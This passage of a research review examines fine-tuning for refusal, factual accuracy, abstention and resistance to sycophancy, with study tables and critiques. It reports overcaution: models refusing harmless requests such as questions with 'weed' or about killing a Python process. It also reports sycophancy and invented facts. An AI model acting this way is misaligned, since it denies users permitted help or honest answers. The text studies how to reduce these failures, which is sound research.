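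score = log( p_harm / (1 − p_harm) ) − log( p_ord / (1 − p_ord) )

Here p_harm is the share of harmful prompts that activate the feature, and p_ord is the same share for ordinary prompts. A positive score marks the feature as safety-related. The logarithms make the score depend on relative differences, so a rare feature can still score highly. For example, a feature active in 2% of harmful prompts and 0.1% of ordinary ones scores about 3, while one active in 52% and 50% scores less than 0.1.

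A simple program then built the training set one prompt at a time, each time adding the prompt that covered the most new safety features per word. Long prompts activate more features of every kind, so when the program didn't divide by length, it chose many long jailbreaks, and the trained model became worse at refusing short, plain requests.

The researchers compared ways of choosing 1,200 harmful prompts from the same pool. A Llama-3.1-8B model trained on a random selection gave unsafe answers to an average of 13% of harmful prompts across six test sets, compared with 9% when trained on the selection with the widest coverage. This suggests that variety does matter when measured finely enough, and that the topic labels in the Egida experiment may have been too broad to show its effect.

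### Over-refusal

Training on safety examples also makes models refuse harmless requests. Bianchi and colleagues tested for this with 50 harmless prompts from an early version of XSTest, a collection of requests that sound dangerous. The prompts include words with a second meaning, figures of speech ("kill time") and harmless targets, such as weeds. After training on 2,000 safety examples, LLaMA-7B refused more than half of them. The model's general ability had not changed, so standard benchmarks would not have revealed the problem.

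Egida's four models differed as much in over-refusal as in safety. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues tested them on OR-Bench, which has a main set of 80,000 harmless prompts that sound harmful and a set of about 1,000 especially difficult ones. Refusal rates stayed fairly stable for three models. Llama-3.1-70B, the safest of the four, began to refuse more after about 2,000 training pairs, and near 4,000 it refused over 20% of the prompts in each set. Its answers to open-ended general questions also moved much further from the reference answers, although its multiple-choice scores held steady.

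The researchers then added data from other sources to create much larger training sets. With 50,000 examples, Llama-3.1-8B refused up to 35% of the main set and 70% of the difficult one. Qwen-2.5-72B remained stable even at 100,000. The Llama models, which had learned to refuse jailbreaks quickly, also went on to refuse too much. They therefore have a maximum useful number of training examples as well as a minimum, and for the 70-billion-parameter model the two are close together.

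Training on a small dataset can still cause over-refusal. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that ten examples were enough to make reasoning models refuse. Each example paired a harmful request with an answer that followed one fixed template. The models learned to connect the template with refusing, repeated it, and also refused many harmless requests. Ten examples can evidently make refusal more likely, but they contain little information about when to refuse.

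STAR-1 has the same weakness, despite its careful selection. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter model's over-refusal rate on XSTest rose from 1.6% before training to 36.4% after STAR-1, and to 41.2% after another method, SafePATH. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a STAR-1 model refusing a harmless request because it contained the word "weed". The paper suggests that reasoning from an external list of rules can make a model too cautious.

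### Do refusals in the training data cause it?

Lu and colleagues found that models can learn to refuse harmless prompts even when their training data contains no refusals. They trained models on ordinary prompts with ordinary answers, and on harmful prompts with harmful answers to avoid. Over-refusal, measured on harmless prompts from XSTest, was low early in training, when the models were not yet safe, and rose as they became safer. Models trained on refusals followed the same curve. Lu and colleagues concluded that over-refusal is not caused by training on refusals such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and that the training method makes little difference to the trade-off between safety and over-refusal.

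Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They took 256 of the safety examples that Bianchi and colleagues had published and mixed them with 1,024 ordinary instructions. Most of the safe answers had two parts: a stock refusal, followed by reasons why the request was dangerous or illegal. Kim and Kim rewrote the answers in several ways and trained a separate model on each version. These are some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

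| Safe answers in the training data | Harmless prompts answered (XSTest) | Harmless prompts answered (OKTest) | Harmful prompts answered (AdvBench) | Harmful prompts answered (MaliciousInstruct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reasons | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 44% | 46% | 2% | 4% |
| Refusal in varied wording, then reasons | 55% | 55% | 2% | 2% |
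| Reasons only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
| Reasons that name the requested act | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% |

Removing the stock refusal raised the model's answer rate on harmless XSTest prompts by 32 percentage points. Its answer rate on harmful prompts rose by four points on one test and did not change on the other. Models trained with and without the stock refusal did about equally well on four sets of jailbreaks.

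In the second row of the table, the fixed opening "Thank you for asking!" did almost as much damage as the stock refusal, even though it doesn't refuse anything. Part of the problem therefore seems to come from repetition. If every answer to a sensitive prompt starts the same way, the model can learn to produce that opening from a crude signal alone, such as the word "kill".

Kim and Kim checked this by attaching the refusal only to prompts that contained one chosen word. When about 51 answers to prompts with "shoot" began with a refusal, the model answered 72% of harmless "shoot" prompts, down from 88%. When the refusals were attached to other words, it still answered at least 88% of them. The effect was less clear for "money", where every version of the experiment lowered the share answered.

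Lu and colleagues show that over-refusal can arise without refusals in the training data, and Kim and Kim show that stock refusals make it worse. Although the studies draw different conclusions, both findings can be true if over-refusal happens because words like "kill" appear almost exclusively in prompts that the model must learn not to answer. Training can then lower the loss by making the model react to the word, whether the data contains a refusal to imitate or a harmful answer to avoid.

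Lu and colleagues' stronger claim, that the method hardly affects the trade-off, is harder to defend. In Kim and Kim's experiment, the same prompts paired with different answers produced very different rates of over-refusal at similar levels of safety. Their measure of over-refusal also looks fairly reliable, because it counts partial refusals and overcautious answers as failures, and the judge model's ratings agreed well with people's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

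### Reasoning before refusing

If a model refuses because of a single word, making it consider the whole request first may help, and this can work without any training. In *Think Before Refusal*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) told several chat models to explain a request step by step before answering it. Llama-2-7B then answered 94% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, up from 84%, and still refused almost all of the harmful ones.

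They then trained 15 base models with 2 to 70 billion parameters on 1,800 ordinary instructions and 200 harmful requests. In the standard version, the answer to a harmful request was just a refusal, while the other version put a short explanation of what the request asked for before the refusal. Llama-2-70B answered 64% of the harmless XSTest prompts after standard training and 96% after training with explanations written by GPT-4. On a separate test of malicious instructions, both versions complied 1% of the time. Explanations written by the base models themselves also helped, though less, and larger models benefited more than smaller ones.

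The experiment also included mixtures of the two kinds of answer. When half of the safety examples included explanations, Llama-2-7B responded to a question about killing a Python process (stopping a running program) by saying that this was generally not recommended, and then suggested restarting the computer. It treated the question as one about programming and tried to answer it when all of the safety examples included explanations.

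This remedy appears to conflict with the STAR-1 results. Every STAR-1 example contains reasoning, yet training on it raised over-refusal from 1.6% to 36.4%. One difference is that Si and colleagues trained on nine ordinary instructions for every harmful one, while STAR-1 contains only harmful requests. The reasoning in STAR-1 almost always identifies a rule that the request breaks, so a model can learn that such reasoning ends in refusal. This explanation is plausible, but no experiment here isolates it, and the two studies also used different kinds of model.

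### Adding harmless look-alikes

A more direct remedy is to train the model on harmless requests that look harmful. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful requests in STAR-1 as harmless ones with a similar structure, and DeepSeek-R1 answered them. Adding all 915 usable examples raised the share of XSTest prompts that two models did not wrongly refuse from 69% to 78%, which recovered only part of what the models had lost. It also lowered the share of safe answers to harmful prompts from 94% to 90%.

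Lu and colleagues had much less success. They added 3,335 harmless examples that resembled harmful ones to 1,000 harmful examples, and LLaMA-7B never became as safe as when it was trained without them. When they strengthened the penalty on harmful answers to compensate, the model began to reply in languages other than English. They suspect the cause was the quality of text written by another model. The harmless examples also outnumbered the harmful ones by more than three to one, which may have contributed.

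Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also advise against mixing safe requests into safety training. Their models already answered ordinary questions and only needed to learn to resist jailbreaks, so they had less to learn from harmless examples. The advice may not apply to base models, which learn to answer and to refuse in the same training run.

Li and colleagues give the clearest evidence in favour of mixing harmful requests with harmless look-alikes. Their dataset, LIS, has 2,400 examples, half of each kind. Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash made each look-alike by rewriting a harmless prompt until a safety classifier flagged it. The same model, acting separately as a judge, checked that the prompt was still harmless. A specialist reviewed 200 of the look-alikes and accepted 91%.

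They then trained a Llama-3.1-8B model on 2,400 examples in three mixtures. With harmful requests only, the model gave unsafe answers to 2% of harmful prompts but refused 56% of harmless ones. With look-alikes only, the figures were 27% and 18%. With the even mixture, they were 4% and 28%, both much closer to the better figure than to the worse one.

LIS also compares well with far larger datasets. These are average results for Qwen3.5-9B, a more recent model than those in most of the studies above:

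| Training data | Examples | Unsafe answers to harmful prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIS | 2,400 | 9.7% | 15.9% |
| TRIDENT-Core, random sample | 2,400 | 4.2% | 35.3% |
| TRIDENT-Core, complete | 26,000 | 3.9% | 37.4% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, complete | 19,000 | 2.8% | 40.4% |
| WildJailbreak, complete | 262,000 | 10.1% | 28.5% |

The two TRIDENT datasets contain only harmful requests. WildJailbreak also includes harmless ones, and LIS matches WildJailbreak's safety with less than a hundredth of the data and far fewer wrongful refusals. In the TRIDENT-Core rows, using eleven times as many examples changed both results by about two points or less.

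Li and colleagues rank LIS first because their overall score gives equal weight to safety and to answering harmless requests. Both TRIDENT datasets left fewer unsafe answers than LIS, so the table doesn't support the claim that less data is safer. The gap was widest for jailbreaks. On one set of jailbreaks, Qwen3.5-9B gave unsafe answers 26% of the time after training on LIS and 9% after TRIDENT-Edge. A developer who expects many deliberate attacks could reasonably prefer the larger dataset and accept the extra refusals.

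Most of this evidence comes from models with fewer than 100 billion parameters. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) extends safety training to a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters and adds harmless prompts to limit over-refusal. It reports that the method improves safety in both small and very large models. But the tests of the largest model mostly used harmful requests, so they give little evidence of how many harmless requests a model of that size would refuse.

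## Reducing hallucination

Refusal training deals with requests that a model shouldn't answer, whereas hallucination usually occurs with questions that it should answer if it can. Training data for reducing hallucination therefore has to account for what the model knows. A model can state fewer falsehoods by getting more of its claims right or by abstaining when it doesn't know.

A model needs much less new information to abstain than to answer correctly. Suppose it can't give the birthdays of 1,000 minor politicians. Specifying one day out of 365 takes about 8.5 bits, so the model would have to learn about 8,500 bits to answer correctly, and these wouldn't help it with the next politician. To abstain, it only needs to learn the rule that it should say when it doesn't know a date, which applies to everyone.

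A model can learn to say "I don't know" only to questions it can't answer if something inside it distinguishes them from the questions it can. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) cite several studies that found such a signal in models' internal activity. Training then only has to connect this signal to the words "I don't know", which the model can already produce. Even training aimed at making a model's claims correct mostly changes which of its possible claims it makes.

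### Pairs made from the model's own answers

An early attempt to get more claims right with DPO came from Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. They wanted to avoid human fact-checkers, who need about nine minutes for one short biography written by a model and had charged another project about $2,000 for 505 of them. Their alternative has four steps:

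1. Llama-1-7B writes ten short biographies of the same person.
2. GPT-3.5 splits each biography into single claims, such as a place of birth.
3. A smaller model checks each claim against Wikipedia. The biography's score is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports, a measure known as FactScore.
4. For every two biographies of the same person, the one with the higher score becomes the better answer in a preference pair.

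Ten biographies of each person make 45 pairs, so the 296 people in the training set gave 13,320 pairs, minus any ties. At the price above, human checkers would have charged nearly $12,000 to check all 2,960 biographies. The researchers also made a set of pairs about medical conditions.

A second scoring method doesn't need Wikipedia. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, and Llama-1-7B answered it 20 times. If 14 of the 20 answers gave the same year of birth, the claim scored 0.7. This method uses the model's consistency as a substitute for truth. With about 20 claims per biography, the training set needs more than a million short answers.

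The 2023 preprint reported an error rate 58% lower for biographies and 40% lower for medical questions than that of Llama-2-7B-Chat, a general chat model. The tests covered 59 people and 50 medical conditions. For the conference version, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) expanded the tests to 125 people and 100 conditions and reported reductions of 53% and 50%. Their detailed results imply a slightly smaller reduction of 47% for biographies, where the share of wrong claims fell from 22.6% to 12.0%.

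These figures compare a base model trained for one narrow task with a chat model that handles every kind of request. When the researchers trained the chat model itself, its share of wrong claims fell from 22.6% to 17.9% for biographies (a 21% reduction) and from 38.1% to 33.3% for medical questions (a 13% reduction). These results are the better guide for a developer who wants to improve a finished model.

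Before preference training, Llama-2-7B made about 13.5 correct and 6.5 incorrect claims per biography. Training on pairs scored with Wikipedia changed this to 19.3 correct and 2.8 incorrect. Training on pairs scored by consistency gave 11.7 correct and 3.5 incorrect, so in that case the model made fewer errors partly by making fewer claims. Leaving a doubtful claim out of a long answer is a form of abstention, so the two ways of reducing falsehoods overlap in practice.

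### How general preference training adds errors

Preference training for helpfulness can increase hallucination. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) first trained Llama-2-70B on answers written by people, then ran DPO on pairs chosen for how well they followed instructions. After DPO, the model's biographies were 22% longer. The number of correct facts in each rose from 21.1 to 24.6 and the number of wrong ones from 26.8 to 35.0, so the model added more than two false facts for every true one. The researchers attribute this to scoring that favoured long, detailed answers, because a model that has to supply more detail than it knows will make some of it up.

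Running DPO only on pairs chosen for factual accuracy reduced wrong facts to 23.9 per biography, but the model became less helpful. A judge preferred its answers to those of the helpfulness-trained model only 41% of the time. The researchers therefore combined both kinds of pair. They also changed the supervised stage so that the model imitated its own answers to factual questions instead of human ones. The final model was as helpful as the one trained for helpfulness alone and made 28.5 errors per biography. This was slightly more than before any preference training, but the final model also stated more true facts.

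Whether training improves a model's accuracy depends partly on where the better answers come from. One approach is to pair an answer the model wrote while looking up documents with one it wrote from memory, and treat the first as better. Biographies written with the documents were more accurate, with 55% of claims correct compared with 39%. But when Lin and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to prefer them, its accuracy fell from 36% to 24%, probably because facts that are new to a model encourage it to guess. Pairs made only from the model's own answers, ranked by FactScore, raised accuracy from 38% to 42%. Developers therefore can't buy one set of factual pairs and use it for every model.

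### Correcting the labels

Where general preference labels favour a false answer over a true one, Chaduvula and colleagues swap the two. Their variant of DPO, called F-DPO, also subtracts a penalty from the margin in the loss:

F-DPO loss = −log σ( β × (margin − λ × Δh) )

Here Δh is 1 if the better answer is factual and the worse one is not, and 0 if both are factual or both are false. When Δh = 0, this is the ordinary DPO loss.

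The constant λ sets how much further the model has to separate a true answer from a false one, and the main experiments use λ = 100. At β = 0.1, a pair with a margin of 50 has almost no effect on training in ordinary DPO, but in F-DPO its weight is still 0.993. It falls to 0.5 only when the margin reaches 100.

The researchers trained seven models and had GPT-4o-mini score the answers out of ten. The hallucination rate here is the share of answers that scored below five:

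| Model | Untrained | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |

"Untrained" means the model had only its developer's own training. Ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate of five of the seven models. F-DPO did better than ordinary DPO on all seven and improved six of them. It made the seventh, Gemma-2-2B, worse, which contradicts the paper's summary that F-DPO consistently improves on the original models.

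Swapping the labels accounts for a good part of the gain. For Qwen2.5-14B, ordinary DPO gave a hallucination rate of 3.6% on the swapped pairs, compared with 8.0% on the original pairs. For Gemma-2-9B, ordinary DPO on the swapped pairs gave 6.4%, slightly better than full F-DPO. A developer who already has preference data could start by checking its labels, without changing the loss function.

GPT-4o-mini had also labelled the training pairs, so a test that needs no judge is a useful check. On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, F-DPO raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy from 50.0% to 58.5%, while ordinary DPO lowered it to 47.2%. At least some of the improvement is therefore real, though the change is proportionally much smaller than the fall in hallucination from 7.2% to 0.8%.

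### How many pairs it takes

Chaduvula and colleagues describe F-DPO as highly data-efficient, because a quarter of the 45,000 pairs gave a factuality score only 5% lower than the full set. They tested this on Qwen2.5-14B:

| Training pairs | Factuality score (out of 10) | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.80 | 7.2% |
| 11,250 | 8.40 | 5.0% |
| 22,500 | 8.73 | 1.2% |
| 45,000 | 8.86 | 1.2% |

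The 5% figure is misleading because the untrained model already scored 7.80. Relative to the untrained model, training on a quarter of the data gave 57% of the full set's gain in score but only 37% of its reduction in the hallucination rate, which remained four times as high as with the full set. Training on half the data did as well on hallucination as training on all of it, so these results support halving the data, though only for one model. Half the data is still 22,500 pairs, many more than the few thousand that were enough to change refusal.

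Beyond a certain point, extra pairs can be useless or harmful. When Lin and colleagues nearly doubled their factual pairs from 3,315 to 6,340, the accuracy of biographies rose only from 44.9% to 45.1%. Chaduvula and colleagues removed the roughly 10,000 pairs in which both answers were false. Three of the five models they tested became worse, but Qwen2-7B's hallucination rate fell from 8.2% to 6.2%, and Gemma-2-9B's from 6.8% to 6.2%.

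Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Under-Alignment*, found clearer harm. As they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on more biography pairs, its accuracy on biographies soon peaked, while its accuracy on short questions about famous people dropped sharply. They also tested questions with a false premise, such as why Albert Einstein won the 1922 Nobel Prize in Physics (he won the 1921 prize). DPO on about 2,800 biography pairs raised the share of correct claims in Llama-3-8B's biographies from 86% to 92%, but lowered its accuracy on false-premise questions from 83% to 56%. The effect varies between models, and the same training raised the older Llama-2's accuracy on those questions from 23% to 36%.

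Pairs with a large accuracy gap between the two answers weren't reliably better either. The researchers suggest that the scores measure agreement with Wikipedia, which may not match what the model has learned.

### Learning from single sentences

A further weakness of these methods is that they label whole answers. A biography with eight correct sentences and two false ones may be the better answer in its pair, and DPO then makes the two false sentences more likely along with the rest. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, used a model that labels every sentence as true or false. Training then ignores the false sentences in the better answer and the true sentences in the worse one. In terms of the DPO loss, each log-ratio becomes a sum over selected sentences:

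better answer: Σ log( π(s) / π_ref(s) ), over true sentences s only

worse answer: Σ log( π(s) / π_ref(s) ), over false sentences s only

Training Llama-3.1-8B on 8,046 questions raised the share of correct sentences in its answers to questions about new topics from 49.2% to 77.5%. Ordinary DPO with the same labelling model reached 68.4%.

The model that labelled the training data also scored the test, so the researchers scored the same answers with FactScore, which had no part in training. By that measure, the share of correct claims rose from 19.4% to 25.6%. The two measures count different things, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. But the gain was 28 points with the judge that made the training labels and 6 points with the separate one, which is a good reason to distrust results that rely on a single judge.

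On biographies, which were absent from the training data, FactScore accuracy rose from 30.3% to 39.4%. Incorrect claims per biography fell by about half, from 31.6 to 15.2, but correct ones also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2, so the model had again partly learned to say less.

In another test, Gu and colleagues sampled many answers to each question and kept the most accurate. The best of 16 answers from the original model was 73% correct on average, slightly better than a single answer from the trained model under the same sampling settings (71%), so the original model was already capable of much of the improvement. The trained model was still ahead when the best of 256 answers was taken from each (94% against 81%), and the researchers conclude that training had changed the model's knowledge. But a model that simply avoids risky claims would also stay ahead in this test, so the result doesn't establish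 that the model's knowledge changed.

In the experiments, a fixed number of questions worked better when they covered more topics. With 2,682 questions, the model reached 69% accuracy when each came from a different topic, and 65% when they covered 894 topics with three questions each.

### Teaching a model when to abstain

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and after each layer it has a vector of numbers, called activations, for every token. Yang and colleagues' method for abstention, CASAL (Contrastive Activation Steering for Amortized Learning), directly adjusts the activations at one layer in three steps.

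To find out what the model knows, the researchers first have it answer every training question ten times. They count a question as known if at least seven answers are correct and as unknown if at least seven are wrong. They drop the rest.

The second step computes where the activations ought to be. The researchers record the activations at the last token of each question, before the model has begun to answer, and average them over each group. The difference between the averages is a direction from "known" to "unknown":

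v = mean activation for unknown questions − mean activation for known questions

Each question then gets a target. If a is its original activation and α sets the size of the shift,

target for an unknown question = a + α × v

target for a known question = a − α × v

An invented example with two coordinates and α = 1 shows the effect. If the average activation is (2, 0) for known questions and (0, 1) for unknown ones, v is (−2, 1). An unknown question at (1, 1) gets the target (−1, 2), and a known question at (1, 0) gets (3, −1). The targets are 5 apart, compared with 1 for the original activations.

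In the third step, the researchers train part of a single layer to produce these targets. The loss is the squared distance between the layer's output and the target, and it doesn't use the example answers. The researchers then put the trained layer back into the model. Earlier researchers made a model admit ignorance more often by adding such a vector to its activations each time it answered. CASAL trains the same shift into the weights, so nothing has to be added while the model is running.

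With 640 training examples, CASAL reduced hallucination at least as much as SFT or DPO did with 12,800. It also used less than a thirtieth of the arithmetic per token that LoRA needs, because training doesn't have to run the rest of the network. But this saving applies only to training, the least demanding part of the work. CASAL, like the other methods, first needs questions identified as known or unknown to the model, and finding 640 of them requires sampling at least 6,400 answers and checking each against the correct one.

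To test transfer, the researchers trained on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and tested on EntityQA, which asks about particular entities. The hallucination rate here covers only the unknown questions:

| Training method | Hallucination rate | Known questions refused | Accuracy on known questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.7% | 12.9% | 95.8% |
| SFT | 23.1% | 29.8% | 80.8% |
| DPO | 18.3% | 22.0% | 87.4% |
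| Reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 17.3% | 85.2% |
| CASAL | 11.7% | 13.8% | 95.8% |

The difference in hallucination between CASAL and reinforcement learning is well within the margin of error. CASAL's clearer advantage is that it refused fewer questions the model could answer. SFT more than doubled those refusals.

The first row may contain a mistake. Its hallucination rate and accuracy match the figures for a different test on TriviaQA to two decimal places, and elsewhere the same paper gives the untrained model's accuracy on EntityQA as 88.6%. The fall from 50.7% to 11.7% is therefore uncertain, though this doesn't affect the comparison between the trained models.

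The advantage was smaller in tests closer to the training data. When trained on one part of TriviaQA and tested on another, CASAL had a hallucination rate of 32.4% and DPO 33.8%. On PopQA, another set of short factual questions, all four methods came within two points of one another, and CASAL lowered accuracy on known questions from 91% to 84%. With plenty of data, the choice of method seems to affect hallucination less than it affects how many correct answers the model loses.

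Yang and colleagues also applied CASAL to a model that answers questions about images. On photographs of dishes, the model's hallucination rate fell from 72% to 33%, but it refused 25% of the questions it could answer, up from 14%. This kind of training therefore also risks over-refusal.

### Rewarding abstention

Reinforcement learning can reward abstention explicitly. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, did this for questions that nobody could answer from the information given, such as a mathematics problem that asks for x² + y without defining y. The model should say "I don't know" and explain what is missing. They started from Qwen2.5-3B, trained it on 4,600 worked examples written by the larger model DeepSeek-V3, and then used reinforcement learning with these rewards:

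| | Question has an answer | Question has no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", with the right explanation | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know", with a wrong explanation | −1 | 0.3 |

If the model solves half of the answerable questions and explains the problem correctly for 80% of the unanswerable ones, abstaining has the higher expected reward only when the model is at least 64% sure that the question has no answer. On an unanswerable question, abstaining earns 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86 on average, and attempting an answer earns 0. On an answerable question, abstaining earns −1, and attempting an answer earns 0.5 on average.

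The same table discourages the model from admitting ordinary ignorance. If a question has an answer that the model doesn't know, a wrong guess carries no penalty and "I don't know" carries a penalty of 1. Abstain-R1 therefore learns to recognise defective questions. To stop inventing birthdays, a model needs to recognise the limits of its own knowledge, which is what CASAL teaches.

Liang and colleagues compared several versions on their own test set:

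| Version of Qwen2.5-3B | Abstains, no answer exists | Abstains, answer exists | Correct, answer exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.4% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
| Five examples in the prompt, no training | 59.2% | 23.2% | 50.4% |
| Worked examples only (SFT) | 51.9% | 17.3% | 55.4% |
| Abstain-R1 | 68.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |
| Abstain-R1, no penalty for needless abstention | 82.4% | 36.2% | 46.1% |
| Abstain-R1, no unanswerable questions in training | 4.4% | 0.5% | 67.5% |

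The original model abstained more often on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. Abstain-R1 trained it to abstain on 68% of unanswerable questions, with few additional refusals of answerable ones. But most of this improvement was possible without training. Putting five examples in the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, raised abstention to 59%. The model evidently already had the ability, and the examples were enough to make it abstain more often. Prompting is also the cheapest option, so developers should try it before reinforcement learning.

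The last row of the table shows how much accuracy on answerable questions was lost by training the model to abstain. Without unanswerable questions in training, the model almost never abstained, but it got 67.5% of the answerable questions right, ten points more than Abstain-R1. Liang and colleagues' claim that their method preserves performance on answerable questions is true compared with the original model, but the same training effort could have produced considerably higher accuracy.

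The penalty for needless abstention also has a large effect. Without it, the model abstained on 82% of unanswerable questions and 36% of answerable ones. CASAL instead manages this trade-off by training on known and unknown questions together and pushing their activations in opposite directions. Both methods include questions that the model should answer, much as some refusal datasets include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

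### Long answers, reasoning models and search

The evidence on abstention comes mostly from short questions with one right answer. Yang and colleagues did not test CASAL on long answers, where a model may know a person's profession but not her birthplace. If the model answered the whole request with "I don't know", it would leave out what it knew. The DPO studies suggest a better response. When Lin and colleagues asked their final model for a biography of Marianne McAndrew, a little-known actress, it gave a fairly short answer, while the model trained for helpfulness gave a detailed one with many errors. For a well-known actor, both models wrote long, mostly correct biographies. Tests of long answers should cover both famous and obscure subjects, because a single average length or error rate would hide this difference.

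CASAL's effect on reasoning models is also unknown. These models may need abstention training more than others, because reinforcement learning on problems that all have solutions never rewards a model for abstaining. In Liang and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on the same base model as DeepSeek-V3, was more accurate than V3 but abstained less. On unanswerable questions from the Abstain-QA benchmark, R1 abstained 9% of the time and V3 31%. Abstain-R1, which has three billion parameters, abstained on 40% of them, though the version of Qwen it was trained from already abstained on 30%. Its training included no Abstain-QA questions.

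Search agents, which can look things up on the web, complicate the choice further. When an agent doesn't know an answer, it should usually search for one, but a model that has learned to say "I don't know" might stop too early. Yang and colleagues suggest that a clearer boundary between what an agent knows and doesn't know could help it decide when to search, but they have not tested this. Liang and colleagues did not test their model with tools either.

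## Reducing sycophancy

A sycophantic model often answers correctly when the user hasn't expressed an opinion, so training only has to stop the user's view from changing that answer. The model has more to learn when the problem is hallucination, because a model that invents a birthday usually has no better answer to give. How well training against sycophancy works depends on which form of sycophancy researchers measure and on whether the model could have answered correctly in the first place.

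### Four forms of sycophancy

Giving in to a user's wrong answer is the easiest form of sycophancy to count, because testers can see when the model switches from a right answer to a wrong one.

A model can be sycophantic even when there is no correct answer to abandon, by echoing the user's opinions. In one common test, the user describes their background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions on a political or philosophical question the model supports. A model that ignored the description would agree with the user about half the time.

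Flattery includes praise and softer ways of protecting someone's self-image. The ELEPHANT benchmark tests for the softer kind, using requests for advice and posts from people asking whether they behaved badly. A judge model checks whether each reply comforts the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's version of events.

A model can sycophantically accept a false premise even when the user offers no argument or opinion. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) tested this by asking models to prove theorems that had been subtly altered to make them false, a request that a sycophantic model meets with a convincing proof.

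Reducing one form of sycophancy doesn't necessarily reduce the others. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested a small open model, SmolLM3, at each stage of its training. Between the base model and the finished one, the rate at which it abandoned right answers under pressure fell from 66% to 43%, but its agreement with users' opinions rose from 71% to 92%. The training experiments below test wrong answers and false premises, not flattery, so they are no evidence that flattery can be reduced with little training.

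### Making the user's opinion uninformative

Wei, Huang and colleagues introduced the best-known early remedy in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023). They added invented user opinions to tasks with known answers, then fine-tuned models to give the correct answer whatever the user thought. The answers and opinions came from existing datasets and a program, so nobody had to write examples by hand.

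The important property of the data is that a claim's truth is independent of the user's view. An invented example with two claims shows the pattern:

| Claim | Target if the user agrees | Target if the user disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| The Danube runs through Vienna | True | True |
| The Danube runs through Madrid | False | False |

If all four cases are equally common, then

P(claim is true | user agrees) = P(claim is true | user disagrees) = 1/2

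The user's opinion carries no information about the target, so a model can lower its loss only by using the claim itself, not by following or contradicting the user.

The method needs a correct answer for every training question. It also assumes that the model can already distinguish true claims from false ones, since otherwise it can only memorise the targets.

### Copying the model's own plain answer

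Consistency training removes the need for correct answers. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested it at Google DeepMind on four Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The version that works on the model's text, which other researchers had introduced earlier, has four steps:

1. Take a multiple-choice question from an existing collection, such as a set of school science questions.
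2. Have the model answer the plain question.
3. Add a sentence in which the user prefers a wrong option, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?"
4. Run SFT so that the model gives its answer from step 2 to the prompt from step 3.

The model supplies its own training targets, and one pass through the data is enough. The paper doesn't give the number of sycophancy examples, but a parallel experiment on jailbreaks used only 830 to 1,330.

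The researchers compared this with DPO on the same prompts. The better answer in each pair was the model's reply to the plain question, and the worse one was its reply to the version with the user's opinion. They also ran SFT on answers that an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had written. For the test, they used MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. "Resists" is the share of questions on which the model did not choose the wrong option that the user suggested, and "accuracy" is the share of plain questions that it got right:

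| Training | Gemma 2 2B resists | Gemma 2 2B accuracy | Gemini 2.5 Flash resists | Gemini 2.5 Flash accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9% | 61.0% | 86.0% | 90.3% |
| SFT on GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers | 61.8% | 52.8% | 81.4% | 66.4% |
| DPO | 72.0% | 60.9% | 73.0% | 89.6% |
| Consistency training | 61.7% | 61.6% | 89.2% | 89.1% |

DPO worked best on the smallest model and made the largest, Gemini, considerably more sycophantic. On the three Gemma models between them, it raised resistance by 2 to 5 points, while consistency training raised it by 10 to 12. The paper doesn't explain why DPO failed on Gemini. The two answers in each training pair may have been too similar, since a model that already resists most suggestions will often give nearly the same reply with and without the opinion. Razin and colleagues found that DPO can backfire on near-duplicates, but nobody has checked whether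 that happened here.

The resistance scores also understate how well some models did, because they count some ordinary mistakes as sycophancy. Gemma 2 2B gets 39% of plain questions wrong. If the user suggests one of the three wrong options at random, the model will choose that option about 13% of the time even if the suggestion has no influence, so its maximum score is about 87%. Consistency training raised its score from 49% to 62%, closing a third of the gap to that maximum. The other four models closed between 30% and 45% of their gaps. By this estimate, more than half of the sycophancy remained in every model.

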